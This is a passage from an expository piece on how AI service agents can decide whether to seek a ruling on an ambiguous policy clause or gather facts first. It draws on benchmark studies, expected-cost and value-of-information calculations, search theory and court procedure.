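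All four models reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of scenarios, and each reached a different one in 13.3%. Agents escalated in 16% of all conversations, while 34% ended in a full refund and 18% in a denial. Every request was designed around an unclear clause, so the low escalation rate suggests that agents usually chose a resolution themselves when they could have escalated.

The models were also inconsistent across repeated runs. The team ran each one three times on 98 of the scenarios and compared the runs in pairs. GPT-4.1's runs agreed 69.5% of the time, Qwen's 46.7%, GPT-5's 34.2% and GPT-OSS-120B's 28.6%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 4.2%, because it is harder for four models to agree than for two runs. Pairs of models from different laboratories are a fairer comparison. They agreed in 26.7% of the scenarios on average, only slightly less often than two runs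 of GPT-OSS-120B.

Several features of the study make it hard to tell how much of this disagreement came from the policy's meaning. The simulated customer varied between runs, so two runs may have ended differently because the agent received different facts. Some of the outcomes are also very similar. In a smaller version about airline bookings, GPT-5's result varied across identical runs in 46 of 100 scenarios, but in only 23 once the researchers merged outcome labels that meant nearly the same thing. Three human experts also disagreed when they marked the plausible outcomes for 10 of the return requests. They found about four per request on average and differed on at least one outcome in nine of the ten.

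The researchers chose their requests by running one model three times on 60 candidates, all of which had an ambiguity. They kept the 35 whose outcome varied and added only five of the other 25. The 4.2% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often an unclear policy leads to disagreement over ordinary returns. In the 25 candidates with stable outcomes, the open readings may all have led to the same result, or the model may have used the same reading every time. Three runs of one model can't show which happened.

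### Two answers to one clause

People who write the answers to such tests can also overlook a possible reading of a rule. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) audits τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a written policy and a program compares the result with a single correct answer. Under the benchmark's airline policy, agents may not modify basic economy flights, but any passenger may change cabin "without changing the flights". The policy doesn't settle whether someone who upgrades out of basic economy can then change flights like any other passenger.

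Two tasks depended on this. In one, the official answer was to upgrade the passenger and then move him to a nonstop flight. In the other, it was to refuse a flight change, and agents that upgraded the passenger first failed the task. The benchmark's developer, Sierra, later revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks for τ³-bench without changing the policy. The customer in the nonstop task now asks to upgrade and then change flights, and the official answer is still to allow it. The customer in the other task now refuses to upgrade under any circumstances, and the official answer is still to refuse the flight change. Cao describes this as taking opposite positions on the same clause.

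The outcome check suggests that this description fits the original tasks better than the revised ones. A customer who refuses to upgrade stays in basic economy and can't change flights on either reading, so denying the change no longer depends on how the clause is read. The nonstop task does depend on it, since only the permissive reading allows the change. But Cao's practical complaint still holds. Sierra changed the facts of one case until the readings agreed, which left the clause as unclear as before. Unless someone repairs the policy, the next customer who is willing to upgrade but hasn't asked to will raise the same question.

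Another repair shows that a table can be wrong even when it includes both readings. The airline policy lets agents offer a certificate for a delayed flight "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". On a strict reading, the change or cancellation has to come first. On a lenient one, the certificate doesn't depend on it. Sierra rewrote the customer as someone who will never change or cancel, and Cao holds that both readings now rule out a certificate. But if the certificate doesn't depend on a change or cancellation, this customer would still seem to qualify. The readings agree only if the lenient one also requires the customer to want a change or cancellation, which nobody had stated.

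### Sampling several readings

An agent can look for missing columns by asking one model or several the same question many times and collecting the answers. This can reveal readings that a single run would miss. In another of the airline tasks, GPT-5 concluded in one trial that the policy prevented it from cancelling a reservation, and in another trial it treated the same conditions as limits on cancelling for a refund.

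The sampling is more informative if the agent fixes the facts first. It can give every run the same row of the table, such as "no wear, activated, bought last week", and ask for an outcome and the meaning of "unused" behind it. Otherwise the runs may disagree because they assumed different facts. *Disambiguate First, Parse Later* (2025) describes a similar procedure for database questions, in which a model lists interpretations and a system runs a query for each, then filters out those with identical results. An agent should drop such a reading only for the current case. A and B give the same outcome for the unworn, never activated pair, but they may give different outcomes for the next customer's headphones.

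Researchers have proposed ways to score how much such answers differ. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the entropy of the verdicts from a panel of "reasonable interpreters". If eight of ten interpreters would refund and two would refuse, the entropy is about 0.72 bits. It is 0 when they all agree and 1 when they split evenly. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) likewise measures disagreement over what a policy permits in concrete cases, rather than over how clear its wording seems. Both approaches are based on consequences, as the outcome check is. But two dissenting verdicts out of ten could reflect a defensible reading or two mistakes, so someone still has to examine the reasons.

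A low score may only mean that the samples missed something. If each run independently has a 20% chance of producing reading B, ten runs will all miss it about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If the chance is 2%, they will all miss it about 82% of the time. Runs of the same model are also not independent. Dong and colleagues note that new outputs tend to resemble earlier ones, so repeated prompting adds less and less diversity. *Disambiguate First, Parse Later* found that models asked to list interpretations usually give only some of them, typically the most straightforward. Using several models should help, since DRIP-R found more disagreement between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 than between repeated runs of either, but different models can still miss the same things.

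Training is another option. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, rewarded models for covering the valid answers to ambiguous requests and for not inventing alternative answers to clear ones. Their models covered more valid answers than the baselines. But the method needs training examples with several valid answers, which a shop is unlikely to have for a policy it has just written.

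Sampling can also produce too many readings. After enough attempts, a model may suggest that headphones count as used once the customer has paired them with a phone in the shop, or even once the courier has carried them. The check will almost never pass if the agent requires every imaginable reading to give the same outcome, but it will pass too easily if the agent excludes too many. No exact rule determines which readings are defensible. The entry on vagueness in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "borderline case" itself has borderline cases, and "defensible reading" seems to have them too.

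A more methodical search starts from the policy's text. Cao asked four questions about each clause: whether it covers the scenario, whether it deals with edge cases, whether it combines clearly with other clauses, and what assumptions it relies on. With AI assistance, Cao found 17 loopholes this way before anyone looked at how agents had behaved, and only five of them showed up in the failures of the agents tested. This search relies on judgment and can miss readings too, but it doesn't depend on a model producing the unusual interpretation. A careful reader who asks what assumptions "unused" relies on might answer that use leaves visible marks, and would then have reason to check the headphones' activation log.

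## Working out which remedy to use first

When the outcome check shows that both the reading of the rule and the facts could change what the agent should do, the agent has to choose which remedy to use first. The best order depends on how much time and effort each remedy takes and how often one makes the other unnecessary, so the agent can compare plans by the total time and effort it expects each to take.

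Suppose a customer wants to return a pair of headphones a week after buying them. The agent has no photo and has not opened the activation log. Opening the log takes 1 unit of effort, getting a photo from the customer takes 3, and getting a ruling from the policy owner takes E. E could be small if the policy owner sits at the next desk, or large if it is a committee that meets once a month. The agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to reading A, under which wear matters, and 0.4 to reading B, under which activation matters. It expects 20% of pairs to show wear and 50% to have an activation on their log.

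These figures are only illustrative. We also assume for now that the three unknowns are independent, so learning one doesn't change the odds on the others, and that the agent must be certain of the right outcome before it acts.

### Three plans for the headphones

Under meaning first, the agent always pays for a ruling. It then needs the photo if the ruling is A and the log if the ruling is B:

E + 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = E + 2.2

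Under facts first, the agent gets both facts for 4 and asks for a ruling only if the readings disagree. They disagree about a pair with an activation but no wear (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4) and about a pair with wear but no activation (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1), which makes half of all cases:

4 + 0.5E

The agent can also open the log first and let the result decide the next step. If the log shows an activation, B would lead to a refusal and A would make the outcome depend on wear. The agent gets the ruling, and then the photo only if the ruling is A, for E + 1.8 on average. If the log shows no activation, the agent gets the photo. A pair without wear then earns a refund on either reading, and only a worn pair needs a ruling, so this branch costs 3 + 0.2E. The two branches are equally likely:

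1 + 0.5(E + 1.8) + 0.5(3 + 0.2E) = 3.4 + 0.6E

| Plan | Expected cost | E = 2 | E = 5 | E = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning first | E + 2.2 | 4.2 | 7.2 | 12.2 |
| Log first, then branch | 3.4 + 0.6E | 4.6 | 6.4 | 9.4 |
| Facts first | 4 + 0.5E | 5.0 | 6.5 | 9.0 |

Meaning first costs least when E, the cost of a ruling, is below 3, the branching plan costs least between 3 and 6, and facts first costs least above 6. Compared with meaning first, the branching plan spends 1.2 more on facts per case but needs 0.4 fewer rulings, so it costs less overall when a ruling costs more than 1.2 / 0.4 = 3. Facts first spends another 0.6 on facts and needs another 0.1 fewer rulings, so it costs less than the branching plan only when a ruling costs more than 0.6 / 0.1 = 6.

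No other order beats the best of these three. Starting with the photo, for example, costs either the same as facts first or 1.2 more than meaning first.

Researchers would call the branching plan adaptive, because the order of its steps depends on what the agent finds. Here that flexibility saves little over the better of the two simple orders. The saving peaks at 0.24, or about 4%, when E is 3.6. A shop could reasonably tell its agent to use meaning first for cheap questions and facts first for expensive ones.

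*Adaptivity Gaps for the Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation Problem* (Hellerstein, Kletenik and colleagues, 2022) compares fixed and adaptive orders for testing the parts of a logical formula. A fixed order takes little space to store, and an agent can run its tests in parallel. But for some families of formulas, the ratio of the testing required by the best fixed order to that required by the best adaptive order keeps growing as the number of parts increases. A larger problem, such as a policy with many interlocking exceptions, could therefore benefit much more from branching than the headphones case does.

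### When a ruling covers later cases

So far, each ruling has applied to one customer. Suppose instead that E = 10 and a ruling also binds the agent in later cases of the same kind. If the agent always asks at the start, it pays 10 once and 2.2 per case, so n cases cost 10 + 2.2n.

The agent could also use facts first and wait for a case in which the readings disagree. Until it has a ruling, each case costs 4 for the facts plus an even chance of paying 10, or 9 on average. That is 6.8 more than a case costs once the agent has a ruling. The first case always carries this extra cost, the second carries it with probability 0.5, the third with probability 0.25, and so on. Those probabilities sum to 2(1 − 0.5ⁿ), so the total is:

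2.2n + 6.8 × 2(1 − 0.5ⁿ) = 2.2n + 13.6(1 − 0.5ⁿ)

For a single case, waiting is clearly better, at 9.0 against 12.2 for asking first, where lower is better. Asking first is already slightly better for two cases, at 14.4 against 14.6, and for ten cases it comes to 32.0 against 35.6. The difference never exceeds 3.6, because an agent that waits soon meets a disagreement and has to ask anyway.

It is simpler to subtract the later savings from the price of the ruling. If the agent expects two cases, a ruling on the first saves 6.8 on the second, so its net price is 3.2, just inside the range where the branching plan is cheapest. An agent that branches on the first case, and uses facts first on the second if it still has no ruling, pays 14.32 on average, slightly less than under either plan above. With three or more cases to come, the net price on the first is close to zero and the agent should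 simply ask for a ruling.

The savings depend on later cases arriving. If the agent thinks there is an even chance of a second case, the expected saving is 3.4 and the net effort is 6.6, so facts first still takes the least effort. The agent should also count cases its colleagues will handle, if the ruling will reach them. The saving also depends heavily on the form of the answer: "Unused means without wear" saves effort on the next return, whereas "refund this customer" may save none.

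### What one remedy is worth by itself

Few shops would insist on certainty about a pair of headphones. If the agent may act on a good guess, it needs to know how much each remedy would improve that guess. The usual measure is the value of information, which is how much learning something before deciding is expected to improve the decision. To calculate it, the agent works out the best action after each possible answer, averages the results over the answers, and subtracts the result it would expect from acting now. If the value of the information doesn't justify the time, money or effort needed to get it, it isn't worth getting on its own.

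At the start, a refund is correct with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68, so an agent that refunds immediately is wrong 32% of the time. The same calculation gives the chance of error after each combination of remedies:

| What the agent learns before acting | Chance of a wrong outcome | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.32 | – |
| Ruling | 0.32 | 0 |
| Log | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Photo | 0.20 | 0.12 |
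| Log and photo | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Ruling and photo | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Ruling and log | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| All three | 0 | 0.32 |

A ruling alone removes no errors, because the agent would refund after either answer. A refund is right for 80% of pairs if the answer is A and for 50% if it is B, so refunding is never the worse choice. The log alone removes almost no errors, but the ruling and the log together remove well over half of them.

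An agent that scores each remedy by its immediate effect will miss the advantage of settling the meaning first. Suppose a wrong outcome costs 20 and a ruling costs 2. The photo is worth 0.12 × 20 = 2.4 and costs 3, the log is worth 0.4 and costs 1, and the ruling is worth nothing on its own. None seems worthwhile, so the agent refunds immediately and loses 0.32 × 20 = 6.4 on average. Settling the meaning first would have cost 4.2 and made no errors. If the outcome must be certain, scoring by immediate effect is even less useful, because no remedy can settle the case alone and so every remedy scores zero.

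*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) describes in general how pieces of information combine. Two sources are substitutes if each is less useful once you have the other, and complements if each is more useful. For someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, a barometer and a look at the sky are substitutes. Temperature and dew point are complements, because rain is likely when they are close together, and you need both to know whether they are.

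In the headphones case, the ruling and the log are complements. The photo and the log are substitutes while the reading is open, but their values add up once the agent has a ruling. As Chen and Waggoner stress, whether sources are substitutes or complements depends on the decision as well as on the sources. They also show that fast methods can get at least 63% of the best achievable value on a limited budget when sources are substitutes, but that no fast method can guarantee any fixed share of it when they are complements. This limit hardly matters with three remedies, because an agent can compare complete plans instead of scoring one step at a time.

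Choosing the remedy that removes the most uncertainty can also give the wrong order. The log removes 1 bit of entropy, the ruling 0.97 and the photo 0.72. This ranks the photo last, although it is the most useful single thing to learn, and the log first, even when a ruling costs 2 and should come first. These errors arise because the agent only needs to know the right action, and much of what it could learn about the case doesn't affect which action is right.

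This point has some experimental support. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an agent that asks the user a question only if the expected benefit outweighs the burden of asking. On ambiguous questions, with GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, two alternatives that aimed to reduce uncertainty gave answers nearly as correct but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. The users were simulated, and only their meaning was unclear, so the experiment did not test an unclear rule combined with missing facts. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also acknowledge that the method is short-sighted because it looks just one step ahead. This could matter a lot in a case like the headphones, where the ruling is useful only in combination with a fact.

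### Weitzman's search rule

Other fields have studied similar ordering problems, and their methods can help the agent if it keeps their assumptions in mind. The best known is Martin Weitzman's rule for searching among alternatives, from *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979).

In Weitzman's example, a firm can develop either or both of two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop and saves 55 or 100 with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and saves 240 with probability 0.2, and otherwise nothing. The firm should develop omega first, even though alpha costs less, saves more on average and is less risky. If omega succeeds, the firm can skip alpha. If the firm starts with alpha, it will want to try omega however much alpha saves. Ignoring delays, the expected net saving is 78 if the firm starts with omega and 75 if it starts with alpha. When Weitzman included development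 times and interest, starting with omega was still slightly better.

His rule gives each option a reservation price, the guaranteed reward that would make the searcher indifferent between taking that reward and paying to investigate the option. Without delays, the reservation price z solves c = E[max(v − z, 0)], where c is the cost of investigating and v is the unknown reward. For alpha, 15 = 0.5 × (100 − z), so z is 70. For omega, 20 = 0.2 × (240 − z), so z is 140. The searcher investigates the options in descending order of reservation price and stops once the best reward so far exceeds every remaining reservation price.

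The rule is optimal if the rewards are independent, the searcher must investigate an option before taking it, and the searcher keeps only the best reward found, even if it was found earlier. The headphones case doesn't meet these conditions, because an activation log is not a reward that the agent can keep and its usefulness depends on the ruling. The log therefore has no reservation price of its own. Weitzman warned that the rule "does not readily generalize".

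The rule does fit the smaller problem of where to look for a single fact. If every source might contain that fact, the rule reduces to trying the source with the highest chance of success per unit of effort. Suppose the purchase date is in the order system with probability 0.7, and checking there takes 1 unit of effort. It is in the customer's loyalty account with probability 0.4, and checking there takes 0.5 units. The agent should try the loyalty account first (0.8 per unit against 0.7), even though it is less likely to have the date.

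If the same till feeds both records, a blank in one makes a blank in the other more likely, and the assumption of independence fails. *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2023) adapts the rule by recalculating the reservation prices after each observation. According to Beyhaghi and Cai's survey, *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a generalised rule of this sort stays within a constant factor of the best fixed order. Getting close to the best adaptive plan is much harder and can require a number of past examples that grows exponentially with the number of sources.

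### Sequential testing and decision regions

Sequential testing comes closer to the agent's problem, because its aim is to reach a verdict. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) reviews this research. A tester wants to find the value of a logical function, such as whether a machine works, but learning each input has a cost. The tester learns inputs one at a time, stops once the known inputs determine the answer, and tries to minimise the expected cost.

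If every condition must hold, it is best to start with the condition that has the lowest ratio of cost to probability of failure. Suppose the agent already has a ruling for A, and a refund requires both no wear and a purchase within 30 days. Checking for wear with a photo costs 3, and the item fails 20% of the time, for a ratio of 15. Checking the date costs 1, and the item fails 5% of the time, for a ratio of 20. The agent should ask for the photo first because, although it costs three times as much, it is four times as likely to rule out the refund. The expected cost is 3.8 with the photo first and 3.85 with the date first, so the order makes very little difference here. If any one condition is enough, the agent should divide cost by the probability of success instead.

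This simple rule assumes independent conditions. While the reading is still open, the function also has a different form, since a refund is due if A holds and the pair shows no wear, or if B holds and nobody has switched it on. Changing the reading from A to B can turn a refusal into a refund or the reverse. Ünlüyurt notes that with functions like this, it can be hard even to tell when the answers so far determine the result. *Cost-Optimal Decision Diagrams for Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation* (2026) allows arbitrary formulas, costs and dependent probabilities, but many versions of the problem are NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast on all large instances. The agent can solve the headphones case by checking every possible sequence of remedies, but it could not do that for a policy with 30 unknowns.

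Javdani, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making*, describe the stopping point in the way that best suits the agent. They group hypotheses about the world into decision regions, each containing the hypotheses for which one decision would succeed. The agent tests until all the remaining hypotheses lie in a single region. A robot reaching for a button, for instance, can stop feeling around once the same movement would press the button in every position it still considers possible. For the headphones, each cell of the outcome table is a hypothesis and the regions are "refund" and "refuse", so this stopping point is the outcome check. Regions may overlap. If the shop would accept either cash or store credit for some pairs, the agent can stop when store credit is acceptable for every remaining combination.

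Their method also gives a more useful score than one-step value. When the regions don't overlap, it weights each pair of hypotheses that call for different decisions by the product of their probabilities, then ranks tests by how much weight they are expected to eliminate. A test eliminates a pair by ruling out either hypothesis. On this measure, a ruling scores well even though it would not change the agent's decision by itself.

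The score is still only a guide, because following it doesn't always give the lowest cost. With E = 2, dividing each remedy's score by its cost gives 0.17 for the log, 0.08 for the ruling and 0.04 for the photo. An agent that keeps choosing the highest ratio opens the log, then asks for the ruling, then gets the photo if the ruling is A. This costs 4.8, against 4.2 for meaning first. Javdani and colleagues prove a limit on their method's cost, but for the headphones it guarantees only that the cost is at most about 7.4 times the lowest possible.

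The method assumes that the probabilities are known and that the true hypothesis fully determines each test's result. The agent would therefore need an accurate log, a clear photo and a policy owner who answers A or B. All of these methods were built for uncertainty about the world, so treating a ruling as another test extends them beyond their original purpose. For example, a policy owner might answer "neither, we allow a brief trial", which adds a hypothesis that the agent left out.

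### Delay, errors and actions that can't be undone

The cost of a ruling usually includes waiting for it, but delay doesn't simply add to E, because an agent can do other things in the meantime. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) separates the costs of delay, searching, submitting a question and answering it. If the agent finds the answer itself and withdraws the question, it incurs the submission cost but not the answering cost. In this model, an agent with other useful work to do can be better off asking sooner, since the person may answer while it works. A purchasing agent might ask its manager about the longest acceptable delivery time and compare suppliers' prices while it waits. Each agent in the model lacks a single requirement and assumes that every answer is correct, so the model doesn't cover an unclear rule combined with a missing fact.

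The same reasoning can change the branching plan. Suppose the log opens instantly and shows an activation, a photo takes a day, and a ruling takes two. If the agent asks for the ruling first and requests the photo only under A, the average wait is 2.6 days. If it requests both at once, the photo arrives first. The photo shows wear 20% of the time, in which case both readings lead to a refusal and the agent can withdraw its request for a ruling. The average wait falls to 1.8 days. Some customers will send an unnecessary photo, which adds 1.2 to the average cost, so requesting both at once is worthwhile if a day's delay costs more than 1.5.

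Deadlines can matter more than any of these factors. *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* (2026) gives an example in which Weitzman's rule does arbitrarily badly because it opens the option with the slightly higher reservation price first and loses the chance to open the other. An agent should save a log that the device will soon overwrite, or photograph headphones while the customer is still at the counter, even if a ruling might later make the evidence irrelevant.

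How much certainty the agent should seek depends on the cost of an error. With E = 10, refunding immediately is cheapest if an error costs less than 25. If an error costs more than about 42, the agent should get enough information to be certain, at a cost of 9.0. Between those values, the best plan is to open the log first. If it shows no activation, the agent refunds immediately and accepts a 12% chance of error. If it shows an activation, the agent gets the photo, then refuses the refund if the pair is worn or seeks a ruling if it is unworn. When an error costs 30, this plan costs 8.3, compared with 9.0 for certainty and 9.6 for an immediate refund.

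The log now has to come before the photo, whereas under facts first their order made no difference. Laura Doval's *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (2017) shows something similar for Weitzman's problem, in that both the best order and the best time to stop can change if searchers may take an option without investigating it. All of this assumes that the shop lets its agent accept some errors. If it doesn't, the agent has no authority to act on an 88% chance of being right.

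An agent can also ask fewer questions when somebody can correct it afterwards. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this by letting the simulated user correct the agent's answer. In a comparison using Llama-3.1-8B, their agent then needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while the other methods needed more.

That finding may not apply to a returns desk, where only some errors get corrected. Customers may complain about a wrong refusal, but they have little reason to report a wrong refund. Suppose a wrong refund costs 30, while a wrong refusal costs 6 because the customer complains and the shop corrects it. Refusing everybody then costs only 0.68 × 6 = 4.1 per case, less than half the cost of being certain. But refusing everybody and waiting for complaints would treat customers badly, and the calculation omits those who give up. If half of those wrongly refused never complain, and each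 of those errors also costs 30, refusing everybody costs 12.2 per case.

### When the probabilities are guesses

A shop may know roughly how many returned headphones show wear, but the probability that the policy owner will choose A is much harder to estimate, especially for a question nobody has asked before. The cost of facts first doesn't depend on P(A), only on how often the readings disagree, which the shop can estimate from past returns. The cost of meaning first does depend on P(A), but it always lies between E + 1 and E + 3. At E = 10, then, facts first is better for any P(A) if the readings disagree in fewer than 70% of cases.

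Small errors near a cutoff also make little difference to the total cost. At E = 5, raising P(A) from 0.6 to 0.7 changes the cheapest plan from branching to facts first, but the two plans cost 6.5 and 6.55, so refining the estimate would be a waste of effort. Choosing the wrong plan far from a cutoff makes a larger difference. For a single case at E = 20, meaning first costs 22.2 and facts first costs 14.

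The assumption that wear and activation are independent may deserve more attention than any single probability. Wear usually comes from use, so suppose that every worn pair also has an activation on its log, while the overall rates stay at 20% and 50%. If the log shows no activation, the pair is also unworn, and the agent can refund it on either reading without a photo or a ruling. Opening the log first is then best whatever a ruling costs. At E = 2, the cheapest plan that starts with the log costs 2.9 and the cheapest that starts with the ruling costs 3.9, whereas starting with the ruling was better under independence. A few unused pairs scratched in suitcases would weaken this result, but an agent that ignored the connection between wear and activation would start with the wrong remedy.

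An agent with no usable probabilities could choose the plan with the lowest maximum cost. For the headphones, that is always meaning first, at E + 3 against E + 4 for the others. This is a poor choice when a ruling is expensive and seldom needed. *Approximation Algorithms for Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation and Stochastic Submodular Set Cover* (2013) mentions a more sensible measure, the ratio of a plan's cost to the cost of the cheapest set of answers that would have proved the result. The agent chooses the plan whose worst ratio is lowest. At E = 10, the worst ratio for meaning first is 3.25, which occurs when the facts alone would have been enough, and the worst ratio for facts first is 1.27. At E = 2, the worst ratios are 1.25 for meaning first and 2 for facts first. In both cases the agent chooses the same plan as it would using expected costs, but without needing probabilities.

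## How courts order questions of law and fact

The costs and probabilities in the headphones example are invented, but courts have long had to choose whether to settle the law or the facts first, and their costs are real. Some procedures have a judge settle the law before any facts are proved. Others make the court wait until it knows the facts, or let the judge choose which to settle first. The reasons judges give for each approach are useful to an agent, although a judge can usually decide what a rule means, while an agent usually has to ask.

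### Ruling on assumed facts

An American defendant who thinks a lawsuit has no legal basis can ask the judge to dismiss it at the outset. The judge accepts the facts in the complaint as true and considers whether they would entitle the plaintiff to any remedy. In *Wood v. Moss* (2014), protesters claimed that Secret Service agents had moved them away from President George W. Bush because of their views. The US Supreme Court ruled for the agents without a trial, because even on the protesters' account the agents had not broken any clearly established rule.

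This order saves the most work when the claim fails, because nobody has to gather evidence. If the claim survives, the judge has learned only that the plaintiff could win, and the parties still have to find out what happened. A returns agent can use the same method by assuming that everything the customer says is true. If both readings of the policy would still lead to a refusal, the agent doesn't need a photo or a ruling on which reading is correct.

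English courts can also try a preliminary issue, which means deciding one question, often a question of law, before the rest of the case. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, gave a well-known warning about this practice in *Tilling v Whiteman* (1979).

Mrs Tilling and Miss Dossett owned a cottage near Canterbury and let it to Miss Whiteman for two years. A statute allowed an owner-occupier to recover a home that she required as a residence. When the two years ended, only Mrs Tilling wanted to live there. The county court judge decided, as a preliminary issue, that one of two joint owners could not rely on the statute, so he heard no evidence about whether Mrs Tilling really required the cottage. The Court of Appeal agreed by two to one, but the House of Lords reversed by four to one and sent the case back to Canterbury for the judge to hear that evidence.

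Lord Scarman pointed out that an extra half-hour or so of evidence would have avoided this. If the judge had disbelieved Mrs Tilling, the case would have ended there. If he had believed her, the Lords' ruling would have been final. Lord Scarman said that preliminary points of law "are too often treacherous short cuts". Miss Whiteman, who had represented herself in both appeals, had to pay the costs of both.

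Lord Wilberforce wanted judges to use preliminary issues mainly when the facts are complicated and the legal question is short and easy. This is close to the sequential-testing rule of starting with the question that has the lowest ratio of cost to probability of failure. Mrs Tilling needed both a favourable reading of the statute and a finding that she required the cottage. Suppose the legal argument took six hours and had an even chance of defeating her claim, which gives a ratio of 12. Half an hour of evidence would have had a lower ratio, and so would have come first under the rule, if the chance that the judge would disbelieve her was more than about 4%. This calculation leaves out the two appeals, which made the legal question far more expensive than it must have looked in Canterbury.

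In *McLoughlin v Jones* (2001), the English judge David Steel later set out conditions for using the procedure. He said that courts should choose only issues that are decisive or potentially decisive, and should decide them on agreed or assumed facts. Those conditions would not have prevented the trouble in *Tilling*, which met both: the point could have ended the case, and the judge had agreed or assumed facts. Steel also told courts to consider the delay that a possible appeal would cause, which might have prevented the trouble.

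### Interpreting a patent before examining the product

A US patent ends with numbered claims, which define what the inventor can stop others from making or using. To decide whether a product infringes, a court first interprets the claims, a step called claim construction, and then compares them with the product. In *Markman v. Westview Instruments* (1996), the US Supreme Court confirmed that the judge must interpret the claims, even if a jury decides whether the product infringes. Trial judges now often hold a separate hearing on claim construction well before trial. The jury needs the judge's interpretation to make the comparison, and once the parties know it, they may see that a trial is unnecessary.

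However, courts have difficulty interpreting a claim well without knowing what the dispute is about. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears American patent appeals, faced this problem in *Wilson Sporting Goods v. Hillerich & Bradsby* (2006). Wilson had a patent on a softball bat containing an insert. A gap separated the insert from the outer wall, so the two worked together as a spring. In August 2003 the trial judge decided that "gap" meant a single continuous space and that "insert" meant a rigid, hollow tube. The parties then agreed to a judgment that Hillerich & Bradsby's bats did not infringe, and Wilson appealed against the interpretation.

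The appeal court had no information about the accused bats, so the judges could not see why it mattered whether the insert was rigid. It emerged during argument that even a pressurised rubber balloon might sometimes count as rigid. The judges compared the appeal to a request for an advisory opinion, a statement of law that no actual dispute requires. In March 2006, more than two and a half years after the first interpretation, they set the judgment aside, suggested broader meanings for both words and sent the case back.

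The Federal Circuit allowed a judge to look at the accused bat to learn which words are in dispute and what the interpretation needs to settle, but not to shape a definition so that it covers the bat or leaves it out. The legal blog NIPC Law, in *Patents US Appeal Court Gets Willies* (2006), called the permitted use common sense. A policy owner asked to define "unused" also needs to know what the dispute is about. Otherwise, they might write a careful definition that deals only with opened packaging when the dispute is about a spotless pair with an evening's use on its log.

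Some trial courts give the judge a few facts before the ruling on meaning. The patent rules of the federal court for northern California require the patent owner to explain which products infringe which claims before the hearing on what the claims mean. They also require the parties to identify the ten terms most likely to matter. The parties prove the remaining facts after the judge settles the meaning.

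A judge can also start with a provisional reading. In *Jack Guttman v. Kopykake* (2002), the Federal Circuit allowed trial judges to revise their interpretation of a patent claim as they learn more about the technology, a practice called rolling claim construction. An early reading can then guide the search for evidence without committing the court to a mistake. But the parties may spend months on facts that a revised reading makes immaterial.

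Early interpretations are often rejected on appeal, but it is hard to tell how much their timing is responsible. Kimberly Moore reported in *Markman Eight Years Later* (2005) that the Federal Circuit had held about a third of the interpretations it reviewed to be wrong. Parties have more reason to appeal doubtful interpretations than clear ones. Until *Teva v. Sandoz*, the Federal Circuit also gave no deference even to a trial judge's findings about technical usage. A high reversal rate could therefore reflect difficult wording or disagreement between courts as much as missing facts.

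Even a ruling from the right authority can leave the next case unsettled. Wilson's bat patent reached the Federal Circuit three times between 2001 and 2008, each time in a dispute with a different company. In 2006 the court said that "insert" meant something inserted or intended for insertion. As Hart would have expected, this definition also consisted of general words. Two years later, in *Miken Composites v. Wilson Sporting Goods* (2008), the parties were again arguing over the word. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports in *Doctrine of Equivalents Must Be Applied on Element-By-Element Basis* (2008) that the court upheld a finding that the bats in that case did not infringe.

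### Establishing the facts before asking another court

A court hearing a case sometimes has no authority to settle what the relevant law means and must refer the question to another court. The procedures for these referrals give more weight to establishing the facts first.

A national court in the European Union that is unsure about EU law can refer a question to the Court of Justice, which interprets the law and leaves the national court to apply it. In *Irish Creamery Milk Suppliers Association v Ireland* (1981), an Irish court asked whether it had referred its questions too early. The Court of Justice said it might be convenient to establish the facts and settle any purely national legal questions first, so that the Court could consider everything relevant to its interpretation. But it left the timing to the national court, which knew the case and could judge what would be efficient.

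The Court of Justice's current recommendations take much the same approach. A national court may refer a question as soon as it finds that it needs an answer, but it should wait until it can describe the factual and legal background in enough detail. Otherwise the Court may interpret the law correctly but give an answer that doesn't help with the case. The Court also declines to answer hypothetical questions.

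US federal courts face a similar difficulty when a case depends on unclear state law. In nearly every state, they can certify the question, which means asking the state's highest court for an authoritative answer. The Uniform Certification of Questions of Law Act (1995), a model for state legislation, allows this only if the answer may determine an issue in the case, so the federal court has to do something like an outcome check before it asks. It must also state the relevant facts, determining them itself if the parties can't agree.

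Neither procedure requires a full trial first. Similarly, an agent could ask about "a pair with no visible wear and one recorded activation" before confirming both facts, as long as it says it is assuming them.

US courts sometimes refuse to interpret a rule because the dispute is not yet ripe, meaning it has not developed far enough for a judge to decide it. The US Supreme Court illustrated this in two cases it decided on the same day in 1967.

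In *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner*, drug companies challenged a regulation that required them to print a drug's generic name every time its brand name appeared on a label. The court agreed to decide the case because the question was purely legal and the companies would otherwise have had to change their labels at once or risk penalties. In *Toilet Goods Association v. Gardner*, cosmetics manufacturers challenged a regulation that penalised companies for refusing access to inspectors. The court declined to decide that case because it did not know when or why officials would order an inspection, and the companies would suffer little by waiting.

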